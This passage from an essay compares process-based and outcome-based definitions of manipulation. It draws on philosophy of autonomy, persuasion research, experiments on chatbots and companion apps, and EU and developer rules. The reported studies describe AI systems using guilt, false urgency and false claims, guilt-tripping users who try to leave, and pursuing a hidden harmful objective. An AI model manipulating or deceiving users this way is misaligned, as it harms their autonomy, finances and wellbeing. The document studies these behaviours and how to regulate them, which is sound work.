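Talbert defends a version of the structural view with an argument about blame. In another of Mele's stories, manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably resent her, because her ill will is real whatever its origin. People also change suddenly in real life, in ways they neither foresee nor control. De Marco and Cyr mention new parents and religious converts, whom we don't usually excuse from responsibility for what they do afterwards.

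John Martin Fischer and Cyr take positions in between. Fischer suggests that our reaction to manipulated people reflects their lack of autonomy, and he thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. If he is right, Talbert could be correct about blaming Beth even if she lacks autonomy. Cyr holds that history can't remove responsibility by itself but can reduce it, much as we soften towards a villain when a film reveals his childhood. On that view, Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be.

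### Asking her how she feels about it

Another approach is to tell Beth what happened and see how she reacts. In his original account of autonomy, John Christman asked whether a person approved, or would have approved, of how a desire developed, provided her approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In his later version, which Quante (2012) quotes in full in *Autonomous by default*, he asks whether she would feel alienated from a value if she reflected critically, under a variety of conditions, on the value in light of how she acquired it. She is alienated in this sense if she feels and judges that the value can't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

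This test can distinguish between people whose present desires fit together equally well. Ann would learn that she came to love philosophy by doing it, while Beth would learn about the dean and the brainwashers and might be horrified.

But Beth might also be grateful. She now values philosophy above everything in her old life, so she may see the dean's plan as a rude way of doing her a great favour. Weimer objects that a person's present mind determines her answer to the hypothetical question, and the brainwashers made Beth's present mind. The same problem arose for Tarsney with Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example of Alice, who might still approve after hearing how her assistant soothed her.

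Christman anticipates some of this by requiring that no "reflection-distorting factors" constrain the person's reflection. Sedation or panic would presumably count, but whether the implanted values count is less clear. If they don't, a grateful Beth passes the test. If they count because of how she acquired them, we have already decided that her history disqualifies them, so asking for her opinion adds nothing.

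Quante also finds it unclear how much alienation it takes to fail Christman's test. Suppose Beth feels uneasy about the dean's plan for a few weeks but keeps working happily. If any unease is enough, she fails, but so do many ordinary people with mixed feelings about their ambitions. If only deep alienation counts, as Quante thinks Christman must mean, Beth passes, and the test may be too weak.

Her answer is still useful evidence. If Beth is horrified, she has a complaint that even someone who classifies by outcome can record.

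### Whether real end states ever match

Mele could stipulate that Beth's values match Ann's, but real influence seldom produces an exact match, because people remember how they came to believe things. In one of Mele's later cases, manipulators leave a woman's memory intact, and her new desire surprises her. Carol can say what changed her mind and which reasons she found convincing. Beth can probably find reasons for her new values, but unless the brainwashers also gave her false memories, she can't remember being persuaded by those reasons.

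Psychologists have studied a more ordinary version of this difference. According to the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are willing and able to think about a message judge it mainly by its arguments (the *central route*). People who are tired, distracted or uninterested rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert (the *peripheral route*). The two routes are ends of a scale of "elaboration", which is the amount of thought a person gives to the merits of the message.

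In an experiment Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman published in 1981, students heard a proposal to make final-year students pass an extra examination. Some believed it might affect them, while others believed it wouldn't start for ten years. The first group responded more to the strength of the arguments, and the second to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

The model also predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought will last longer and better resist counter-argument. Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested this in 1992 by comparing people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. An advertisement for an answering machine gave both groups similarly favourable attitudes, but two days later these had faded less among the people who enjoy thinking. In a second experiment, about a food additive, that group was also less swayed by a message that contradicted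 an earlier one.

If this is right, two savers who like the riskier fund equally may react differently to an article criticizing it. One studied the charges and past losses, while the other barely read them and went along with the assistant's confident tone. They would get the same score on a survey before reading the article, but might get different scores afterward.

### One route or two

In 1999, Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson proposed a rival theory with only one route, the *unimodel*. They argued that people treat arguments and cues alike as evidence. A saver who reasons "the charges are low, so this fund is a good choice" and one who reasons "an expert recommends it, so this fund is a good choice" are both drawing a conclusion from a premise. The second inference is easier, but the kind of process is the same.

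Kruglanski and Thompson also thought that earlier experiments had mixed up the type of information with its difficulty. Researchers usually described the speaker briefly and then presented long arguments. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the speaker long and complicated, it influenced people who cared about the issue, while short, simple arguments influenced people who didn't. Petty and his colleagues replied that their model had always allowed information about a speaker to serve as an argument and treated the amount of thought as a matter of degree.

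Large studies support the general idea that thinking more makes people more sensitive to the quality of arguments, but the effect may be modest. A 2016 project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities failed to reproduce one finding, that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu reproduced it in 2017 with a revised procedure. Ebersole and colleagues then repeated that procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants and found the effect again, but it was much smaller.

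This gives us little reason to choose between the theories, because Kruglanski and Thompson also expect people who think more to make better use of complicated evidence. These replications also didn't test how long attitudes last. The 1992 experiments did, but they compared different kinds of people, who may differ in more than how much they thought about the messages. So the claim that more thought makes attitudes last longer is plausible and has some support, but it is less secure than textbook accounts of the two routes suggest. It also doesn't require two routes, because a single process done more or less thoroughly could produce the same difference in how long attitudes last.

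### Differences that behaviour reveals

Suppose 100 savers think carefully about accurate facts and another 100 respond mainly to flattery. On Monday, all 200 favour the riskier fund. Two weeks later they read an article criticising the fund, and only 70 of the first group and 30 of the second still favour it. The two influences would look equivalent if outcomes were measured only on Monday, but measuring them again after the article would distinguish the two without anyone reading the transcripts.

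But it would distinguish the groups much better than the individuals. Of the 100 savers who still favour the fund, 30 do so because of flattery. An investigator who assumed that everyone with a lasting opinion had formed it from the facts would be wrong about those 30.

She would also be measuring how much the savers thought, not whether anyone manipulated them. A patient who accepts an honest doctor's advice without thinking about it may hold a fragile opinion, while the saver in version 3, who reasons carefully from the fund's good years, may hold a firm one.

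A different follow-up might expose version 3. Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported in 1953 that one-sided and two-sided broadcasts about an issue persuaded students about equally well. But among students who heard the opposing case a week later, the effect of the two-sided broadcast survived much better. By analogy, a saver who has heard only about the good years might change her mind when she learns about the losses, while one who already knew about them would not.

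An outcome account can include all of these differences. It can cover how long a belief lasts, how it holds up against new information and whether the person can explain it. If it treats dispositions as part of the outcome, it can also cover what she would do on learning about the losses, even if she never learns about them.

If Beth's brainwashers did a perfect job, including the false memories, she and Carol would give the same answers to every question and respond the same way to every new argument. They would also be functionally equivalent, since each state in Beth's mind would play the same role as its counterpart in Carol's. If Beth is still less autonomous, the difference lies entirely in the past, so no test of either woman would reveal it and no outcome account could include it.

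An investigator could still discover from the dean's files that Beth was brainwashed. Someone who classifies influence only by its effects would have to say that this discovery makes no difference to what kind of influence it was. Frankfurt's account doesn't commit him to that, because he can hold both that Beth's devotion to philosophy is now fully her own and that the dean manipulated her to produce it.

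## What experiments show when process and outcome are measured separately

A thought experiment can stipulate that Beth's brainwashing worked, but researchers who study chatbots have to test what works, so they need to measure both what the system did and what happened to the person. In a March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues measured *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy*, which is how much people change after talking to it. The model used these techniques far more often when the researchers told it to, but its effect on people was usually no larger.

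### Techniques and changes in the same conversations

The nine studies had 10,101 participants in total, with one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). About a third of the participants read flip cards with short written arguments for one side. The rest talked to a language model instructed to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, which Akbulut and colleagues call *explicit steering*. In the other half, it was given only the goal.

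The finance task closely resembles the savings case. British participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a riskier one, heard the case for one of the funds from the model or the cards, and then divided the money again. A participant counted as having *switched* if most of her money started in the other fund and ended in the recommended one. If she already leaned towards the recommended fund, her belief counted as *strengthened* when she moved at least half of the remaining money into it. Participants then received a real £1, which they could keep or invest in their chosen plan, and an offer to talk to a financial adviser.

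The other tasks were similar. In the policy task, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the health task, they chose between two invented food supplements, and could then ask for advice or spend some of their bonus on a trial supply.

The table gives the percentage of people in each group who changed or acted, calculated from the study's counts. The last column shows whether the difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant.

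| Task | Change or action | Cards | AI told only to persuade | AI told to manipulate | AI groups differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 | No |
| Policy | Switched | 31 | 46 | 49 | No |
| Policy | Signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 | No |
| Policy | Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 | No |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Yes |
| Finance | Switched | 35 | 62 | 65 | No |
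| Finance | Asked for advice | 17 | 19 | 20 | No |
| Finance | Invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 | No |
| Health | Strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Yes |
| Health | Switched | 46 | 41 | 55 | Yes |
| Health | Asked for advice | 20 | 21 | 21 | No |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 | No |

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the replies for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging an out-group, making people doubt their sources of information, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

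They counted techniques only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model's accuracy only on that subject. So only the first four rows of the table compare process and outcome directly. Explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies containing a technique but didn't clearly change any of the four outcomes.

The count also depends on who the model is talking to. Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with language models playing the participants, and the rates rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without it. When they told the model to help the simulated participant decide, instead of giving it a side to argue for, the rate was 1.9%. So in these simulations, giving the model a side to argue for was enough to produce a good deal of manipulation.

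### What follows from the weak link

The extra techniques may have had an effect even though the two AI groups didn't clearly differ. In the policy task, 49% of people switched under explicit steering and 46% without it. Given the number of participants, the true difference could plausibly range from about three fewer switches per hundred people to nearly ten more, which would be enough to matter in a close election.

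The count of techniques is also imprecise. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of harder cases. Experts didn't agree closely with the model on the hard cases, and they agreed even less with lay raters. Labelling mistakes make it harder to tell which individual techniques matter, but they don't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, because Akbulut and colleagues assigned people to those groups at random.

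The eight techniques also leave out much of what philosophers have called manipulative. In the savings case, the judging model should flag the midnight deadline in version 2 as false urgency, but none of the eight techniques covers the omissions in version 3 or the flattery in version 4. The cards in the finance task were also selective. Each participant in the card group read three points in favour of one fund and three against the other, which El-Sayed and colleagues might call cherry-picking. So the study compared conversations with another kind of one-sided influence, not with neutral information.

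Efficacy has the opposite problem, because it counts honest persuasion along with manipulation. A participant who understood the funds better after a conversation and sensibly moved her money counts the same as one the model frightened into moving it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI may have done so well in finance because talking to it helped people engage with the technical details. If that is right, part of the effect in the finance rows is closer to teaching than to manipulation.

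To help separate the two, researchers could give another group all twelve cards about the British funds (three for and three against each) and plenty of time, then ask how they would divide the money. This would be a rough version of the comparison Tarsney proposes. As it stands, the study shows how far people moved, but not whether they would endorse the direction.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without particular techniques. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model promoted. Disparaging an out-group and raising doubts about people's sources of information were associated with more belief change. These results come from the corrected version of the paper, in which the team fixed an error it had found in its data filtering. The correlations are exploratory, and the team didn't adjust them for multiple comparisons.

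A correlation like this can be negative even if the technique works. Suppose an assistant talks to 200 savers. Half of them are receptive, and 80 of these 100 make a transfer without hearing an appeal to guilt. The other 100 resist, so the assistant tries to make them feel guilty, and 20 of them make a transfer, twice as many as would have otherwise. But 80% of the savers who didn't hear the appeal made a transfer, compared with 20% of those who did, so guilt appears to make people less likely to transfer.

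The result shows that an evaluator can't use a count of these eight techniques to estimate how much a model will change people's minds. But even a perfectly measured weak link between the two wouldn't settle how to define manipulation. Across towns, the number of break-ins might be only weakly related to the value of what burglars steal, and that wouldn't tell us whether burglary consists in breaking in or in causing a loss. Someone who defines manipulation by technique can say that the model manipulated people more under explicit steering but was no better at it. Someone who defines it by effects can say that many of the flagged replies weren't manipulative because they didn't tend to mislead anyone.

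### The persuasive power of facts

The amount of information these systems provide might explain why they persuade people, if guilt and fear don't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations with people in the UK about 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. One simply told it to be as persuasive as it could, and another told it to provide facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's own moral values, or use "deep canvassing", in which a persuader draws out someone's experiences and listens without judging.

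The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions at random, these differences are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations for guilt and fear. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

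Lin and colleagues found something similar in experiments on elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two or three points out of 100. Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies, and providing factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive.

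Some of the claims that the AI systems presented as facts were false, which makes this result less encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI systems will persuade people with reasons. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of claims were accurate overall. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to provide facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

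Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training. With that combination, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, it made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. People talking to the more persuasive AI therefore received six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

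In the election experiments, the models were told to stick to the facts but still made some false claims. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, adds that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in the US, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so on the hidden-influence account the attempt wasn't hidden, although they may not have known which claims were false.

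### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly limited how much the AI could write. It compared AI systems (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

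The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. With these limits, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

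This experiment comes closer to showing what makes the AI persuasive, because the researchers changed the process and measured the outcome. The test is imperfect because the limits changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. But people's ratings of how much they felt they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell almost twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

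The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

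Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI could change what people did. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

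The most effective technique may depend on which outcome researchers measure. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier work, the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information, which are effective at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A company that tested its model only on attitudes could therefore miss a technique that gets people to act.

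The donation study also shows how hard it is to measure what goes on in people's minds by asking them. Participants rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging donations, such as stirring emotions, making them anticipate regret, and getting them to plan their gift. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven, although it was instructed to use only one. The AI may have used the others anyway, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who felt convinced may have given their partner high marks for everything.

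### When some of the facts are false

Suppose the assistant makes 22 claims about the riskier fund in 15 minutes, and seven of them are false. Nobody told it to lie, but its developers wanted it to be persuasive and told it to use facts, and it made more claims than it could get right. The saver believes nearly all the claims and moves £4,000.

On the trickery account, this isn't manipulation unless somebody was trying to mislead the saver. The 2025 experiments give some reason to think the false claims are a by-product of trying to persuade people rather than what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. By the test Ward and colleagues propose, the saver's false beliefs might be a side effect, because the assistant would persuade her just as well with 22 true claims.

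That experiment is weaker than it sounds, though, because telling the model to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The two sets of conversations were therefore nearly equally accurate. A better test would keep the number and style of the claims the same but make far more of them false for one group.

It is harder to say whether the assistant bypassed the saver's reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the list's length as a sign of a strong case, without thinking much about what is on it. The first two explanations are compatible with careful reasoning, while the third is the kind of shortcut that defenders of the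 bypassing account have in mind. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

People also had little time for careful reasoning. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and at 37 claims in that time, a person has about 23 seconds to read each claim, think about it and reply. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to find objections. When the researchers contacted people again months later, the AI's effects had not faded faster than those of human persuaders, though one might expect them to if this explanation is right.

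It seems reasonable to object to speed only when the system doesn't take enough care over accuracy, because the saver then has to check the claims herself and has no time to do so. If the pace itself were a manipulative technique, an assistant that gave her 22 true and relevant facts at the same speed would also be manipulating her, even though she could save the transcript and check it the next day.

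The saver may process true and false claims in the same way, so an account based only on her processing can't distinguish a flood of accurate facts from a partly false one. The two floods differ in technique, which an investigator can discover by checking the claims, and perhaps in source, if the developers rewarded persuasion and neglected accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition can cover the partly false flood because it includes misrepresentation. Klenk's indifference view can also cover it if the assistant used whichever claims worked.

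As with the invented deadline, Tarsney would call each of the seven false claims deceptive about its own subject, even if the conversation left her closer to the transfer she would endorse.

### Testing a technique directly

The experiments on political persuasion varied a model's general approach. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied much narrower techniques by looking at how companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, respond when someone says goodbye. They collected 1,200 farewells and sorted the apps' replies by technique. More than a third of the replies used at least one technique such as appealing to guilt, hinting that the user would miss something interesting, or ignoring the goodbye.

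Four experiments compared how people responded when an AI answered their goodbye with an ordinary reply or a manipulative one. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves.

De Freitas and colleagues chose which reply each person saw, so guilt trips couldn't be reserved for people who were already determined to leave. This avoids the problem with the correlations for guilt and fear. The experiments also show why it matters to study how an effect came about. If engagement were the only measure, five furious messages from a user telling the app to let her go would count as a success. The same techniques also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so the outcome also depends on how far ahead we look.

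Another design keeps the technique the same and changes what the person knows about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from an AI agent that had a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how they might work, and revealed the hidden incentives behind them. These people's beliefs shifted 78% less towards the agent's objective than the others' did.

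The result suggests that much of the agent's influence depended on people not recognising what it was doing, which fits the hidden-influence account. In early interviews, one participant reported having felt pushed without knowing how, and said the labels made it clearer. But people also read in the interface that the agent had harmful motives, which might have made them distrust everything it told them. They rated the agent as less reliable and its advice as less usable. As with the notice about the assistant's sales training, a fair test would also attach the same warnings to an honest agent.

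### Measuring outcomes alone

Most of these studies measured changes within minutes of a single conversation, but some of the outcomes that worry people most, such as dependence, develop over weeks. In 2025, Fang and colleagues ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned people to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but didn't sort the chatbot's replies by manipulative technique.

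People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. Fang and colleagues didn't control how much people used it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Neither explanation requires manipulation, because people could form a habit of using a warm, honest chatbot as well as one that made them feel guilty for leaving.

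Someone who defines manipulation by a long-term loss of independence would want to know whether the chatbot caused the dependence, while someone who defines it by technique would also need the transcripts. A trial could serve both by combining the two designs. For four weeks, half the participants would use a companion that accepted their goodbyes, and half would use one that used guilt trips to try to keep them talking. If both groups became equally dependent, the guilt trips would still be objectionable, but removing them wouldn't solve the problem of dependence.

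## How laws and developers' rules draw the line

A law on companion apps could ban a technique, such as guilt-tripping users, or an outcome, such as making them dependent. Regulators could enforce the first ban with transcripts, but for the second they would need evidence about users' lives. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. It bans AI systems that use certain techniques, but only where those techniques distort people's decisions and are likely to harm somebody. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

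### Article 5(1)(a), clause by clause

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions. A system must meet all of them:

1. Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
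4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the decision and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

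The Act doesn't define the techniques in the second condition, so the European Commission has tried to define them. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example with images that flash by in a video too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques are harder to define. The Commission describes them as techniques whose design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses.

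As the European Commission reads it, "purposefully" can cover a system that manipulates people even if no human wanted it to. The system might do so because its training data contained a lot of manipulation, or because manipulation earned it better ratings. The unintended flattery in version 4 of the savings case could therefore meet this condition, although it doesn't meet any definition that requires an intention.

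The source of a message can still matter. The Commission doesn't count manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken suitable precautions against serious harm. Hallucinations may be exempt too, particularly if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. So a deadline the model hallucinated might not count as a deceptive technique, but the same deadline probably would if the model had learned that hurried savers buy more. Pepp and colleagues would distinguish the two cases the same way.

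The Commission also points to recital 29, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, which extends the ban to people who notice the influence but can't control or resist it. The ban could therefore cover a user who knows her companion app is making her feel guilty but keeps using it. On Susser and colleagues' account, the attempt to manipulate her would normally have failed if she noticed it.

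The phrase "the objective, or the effect" in the third condition widened the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the initial proposal named only subliminal techniques and applied only to systems intended to change behaviour. The European Parliament's June 2023 version, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), already included manipulative and deceptive techniques and covered unintended effects. The objective can belong to the company that made the system, the company using it, or the system itself.

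The clause about the changed decision, read literally, requires someone to have actually decided differently. The European Commission reads it more loosely, borrowing from EU consumer law, where an authority needs to show only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. On this view, the false deadline could meet the condition even if one saver checks the fund's website and leaves her money where it is. A court might still insist on the literal reading.

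A changed decision isn't enough to trigger the ban. In version 1, accurate facts led the saver to move her money, which she wouldn't otherwise have done. Version 1 falls outside the ban because those facts didn't impair her ability to decide. For the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behaviour. In version 3, the assistant told the saver only true things but left her without an understanding of the risks. The Commission notes that, in consumer law, accurate information can also mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision.

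Tarsney judges the saver's decision by what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, while this clause requires only that her decision differ from the one she would otherwise have made. The false deadline could therefore meet the Act's condition even if it brought her closer to the amount she would endorse, as long as it impaired her ability to decide.

Authorities usually have to consider the average person in the group the system targets. That works badly for a message written for a single reader, so the Commission also allows authorities to consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. This avoids some of the problems that personalised messages caused for Tarsney's "tends to", though an authority would then have to learn a lot about that person.

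The last condition, significant harm, can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Moving £4,000 into a legitimate but riskier fund probably doesn't significantly harm a saver who can move it back next week. The harm might be significant if the assistant did the same to 100,000 customers, or to retired people who couldn't rebuild their savings. Psychological harm can build up slowly. The Commission's example is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour.

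### Whether the Act defines manipulation by harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. Akbulut and colleagues say that the Act and its Code of Practice define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". They are right that the clause requires harm, but their description understates the technique requirement. An assistant that honestly recommends a fund doesn't breach the clause, even if the fund collapses and the saver loses everything.

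The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort, but the Commission thinks the benefit to their health outweighs it, so the ban doesn't apply. Yet the Commission discusses the chatbot under the heading of manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The harm condition therefore limits which manipulative systems the Act bans but doesn't define manipulation.

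Akbulut and colleagues' summary also leaves out the text's reference to purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which chatbots are more likely to use. It mentions subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which a separate clause covers.

Their reading has some support, though, because the Commission partly defines the techniques by what they do to people. For instance, false information counts as a deceptive technique if it has the objective or the effect of deceiving people and undermining their choices. Consent matters too. In the Commission's view, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. The same stimulus may therefore be manipulative in one app and acceptable in another, so an investigator can't simply check a transcript against a list of techniques.

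Some researchers want a more definite list of techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's key terms as vague and proposes definitions. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) take three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from cognitive psychology and behavioural economics and show how an AI system might use each. This would help companies know what to avoid, but any list of eight techniques will leave others out.

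### Rules about what a model could do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. For the most advanced models, the risks developers must assess include harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

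Akbulut and colleagues' description fits the Code better than it fits Article 5. Distorted beliefs and behaviour are outcomes, and "persuasion" covers almost any method. But "strategic" concerns the source of the influence, and "distortion" implies that some changes of mind are acceptable. For example, a campaign that accurately informed millions of voters would change their beliefs without obviously distorting them.

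Google DeepMind uses a similar test internally. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes further precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative capabilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if those changes could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

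Most of this wording describes effects. Only "manipulative" refers to the method, and the definition doesn't specify which methods count. A model that repeatedly used guilt trips without changing anyone's mind wouldn't reach the level. In the terms of Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, efficacy is more directly relevant to this threshold than propensity. But an evaluator would still need a way to separate manipulation from honest persuasion, since efficacy includes the effects of both.

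### Enforcement and new bans

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. According to an overview in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series, nobody had announced any enforcement about a year after the bans began to apply. Responsibility for enforcement is highly scattered, according to the same overview, and several authorities sometimes share it within one country.

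The Commission's AI Office used its investigatory powers under the Act for the first time on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of general-purpose models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The requests concerned the models themselves, not whether a particular chatbot had manipulated its users. It is still largely unclear how much evidence of a technique, an impaired decision or a harm would satisfy a court.

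Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate or "manipulate" child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that "manipulate" here means altering the material. The ban covers a provider if the system is intended to produce such output, or if its design makes the output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

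Nobody has to show that these images changed anyone's decision or caused anyone significant harm. That is reasonable, because creating such an image without consent wrongs the person in it even if nothing else follows. Many compliments and countdown clocks, by contrast, are harmless, and banning them all would forbid a lot of ordinary conversation.

### One rule about effects and two about methods

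California's consumer privacy law comes closer to classifying by effect alone. It defines a *dark pattern* as a user interface designed or manipulated with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The law doesn't count agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent. The accompanying regulations make the business's intention a factor but not the deciding one. A business that learns its interface has this effect and doesn't fix it may be responsible even if it never meant to mislead anyone.

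The regulations also contain rules about method. For example, a business shouldn't make the more private option take longer to choose than the less private one. A company can quickly check its website against such a rule, whereas measuring whether a design substantially impairs choice might take a large experiment.

AI developers' own rules focus on methods. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says in its 2025 versions that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. These examples describe version 3 well, but the rule also depends on whose agenda the assistant is pursuing. If the bank told the assistant to promote the riskier fund, someone could argue that the agenda was the bank's. A better basis for objecting would then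 be the separate rule against withholding information in ways that would materially alter the user's understanding.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude appeal to people's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and tells it not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, the constitution treats that as a warning sign.

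The constitution also takes some account of effects. Its rule against encouraging users to depend on Claude makes an exception for dependence they would endorse on reflection, which resembles Tarsney's standard. But most of its rules apply as soon as Claude writes a message, whatever the reader does next.

### The savings case under three rules

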